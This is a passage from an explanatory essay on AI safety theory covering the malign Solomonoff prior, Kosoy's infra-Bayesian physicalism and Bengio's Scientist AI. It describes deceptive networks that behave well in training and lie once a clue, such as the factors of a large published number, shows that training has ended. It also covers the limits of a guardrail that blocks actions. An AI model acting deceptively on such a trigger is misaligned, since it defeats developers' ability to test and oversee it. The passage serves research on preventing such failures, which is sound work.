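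Kosoy also proposed training a network on a huge variety of artificial worlds and rewarding it for declining to predict when the evidence is ambiguous. If the real world resembled a random draw from the same collection, the network couldn't tell that training had ended. Hubinger replied that any useful system would see real text, which is full of clues that it has. For example, a network could wait to lie until it saw the factors of a very large published number. Developers who can't factor the number can't include that clue in training, however many artificial worlds they generate.

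### Changing the prior by hand

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests choosing the universal machine at random, based on very precise historical data. If the agents can't predict which machine someone will use, they lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu thought they could gain by targeting it. The remedy works only if the agents can't simulate the history with little compute, and agents in different worlds can't coordinate to cover all the possible machines.

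Randomisation is a possible defence for the ideal predictor, where an inner reasoner has to predict from another universe which machine the developers will choose. It has almost no bearing on a deceptive network, because training builds the reasoner inside the network that the developers are using. Training already randomises the starting weights and the order of the data, and changing the random seed won't help if the method favours such reasoners whatever the seed.

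In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested a different change to the prior, meant to offset the bits that simulators save by having a short bridge rule. The prior would first draw the laws of physics, favouring short programs. It would then draw a bridge rule by picking a simple machine with many internal states and wiring them together at random. Long bridge rules would be normal under this prior, so a short one would give simulators little advantage.

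Christiano worried that a program could run every possible computation and leave the bridge rule to select the relevant one. Kosoy calculated that this would make the hypothesis far less probable, because few random machines would make the right selection. Christiano was still wary of writing a prior by hand, since he thought agents could exploit any mistake in it. Kosoy answered that many mistakes would be harmless, because agents who evolved in a world that the mistake makes more probable would tend to share the mistake.

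### Removing bridge rules

Kosoy doubts that asking for help can work as long as hypotheses describe only a system's own inputs. In a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that a system that stops at every small disagreement between hypotheses will never do anything. In Kosoy's view, a system that tolerates some disagreement will follow the simulator hypothesis, because a short bridge rule makes that hypothesis astronomically more probable than the true one.

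Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, is an attempt to do without bridge rules. Kosoy explains it to Daniel Filan in episode 14 of AXRP. The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for any hypothesis to describe completely. Suppose a system sees one binary digit a day. The digits on even days follow a pattern, but the system knows nothing about those on odd days. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the digits on odd days, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn the pattern on even days too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions that agree about the even days and together allow anything on the odd ones. The system chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the set. If the real world is anywhere in the set, the system is guaranteed to do at least that well.

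The "physicalism" part makes each hypothesis describe the world from outside, with no special place for the system. The system knows its own source code and searches the described world for places where that code is running. It expects to see the inputs that the code receives there, and it compares them with what it has actually seen.

Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over a robot's camera. A system whose hypotheses are framed only in terms of its inputs can add a rule that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, with little added complexity, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of an input. A physicalist system describes the world from outside, where the covered camera is one obscure event among countless others. A law of physics that singled out this event would be extremely complicated, so the physicalist system gives such a law almost no weight.

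Simulators would no longer save bits by writing data somewhere easy to describe, because hypotheses wouldn't have to specify where the data are. They might keep some influence, because a world in which they run the system's code also contains the system. How much they kept would depend on that world's weight under the theory, relative to the ordinary world's.

A trained network meets few of the theory's conditions. It doesn't search candidate worlds for its own source code, and developers don't choose the form of its hypotheses. Steven Byrnes objected to Kosoy that programmers won't have such fine control over what an AI considers. He thinks any bridge rules, even in people, emerge from a complicated mixture of learning processes and experience. A few months before publishing the theory, Kosoy had said that details of the infra-Bayesian approach still needed work, and that specifying the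 right prior would take researchers most of the way to building a general AI. Someone would still have to find a practical learning method that follows the theory, then prove that it is both safe and accurate enough to compete with ordinary networks.

### Training a network towards the Bayesian answer

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions while accounting for uncertainty about those theories, so that it doesn't rely on a single theory that happens to fit. Exact Bayesian averaging over theories is impractical, so neural networks would learn to approximate it, and the approximation should improve with more computing power.

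Their case against hidden agency rests on the training target, which is the single probability that Bayes' rule allows given a prior, some data and a question. A network that gave this probability for every question could not skew its answers to serve an aim of its own. Training would also not reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

This argument is sound for a network that has reached the target, but real networks only get close, and a low average error doesn't rule out rare deceptive answers. More computing power would reduce the average error but might not remove those answers, especially if the network could distinguish questions that training covered from those it didn't. The proposal therefore needs evidence about gradient descent as well as a proof about the best possible answer.

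The correct Bayesian answer also depends on the prior. The ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule perfectly, and the dispute about malign hypotheses is over what it would then predict. Scientist AI could avoid simulated civilisations by considering only theories that people can read and judge. But these theories would have to contain as much knowledge as an ordinary network, a difficulty that made Christiano doubt his own scheme.

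Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Nobody would see what a blocked action would have done, so false alarms would go undetected. If it approved a harmful action, the outcome would be evidence against its estimate, but only after the harm had occurred.
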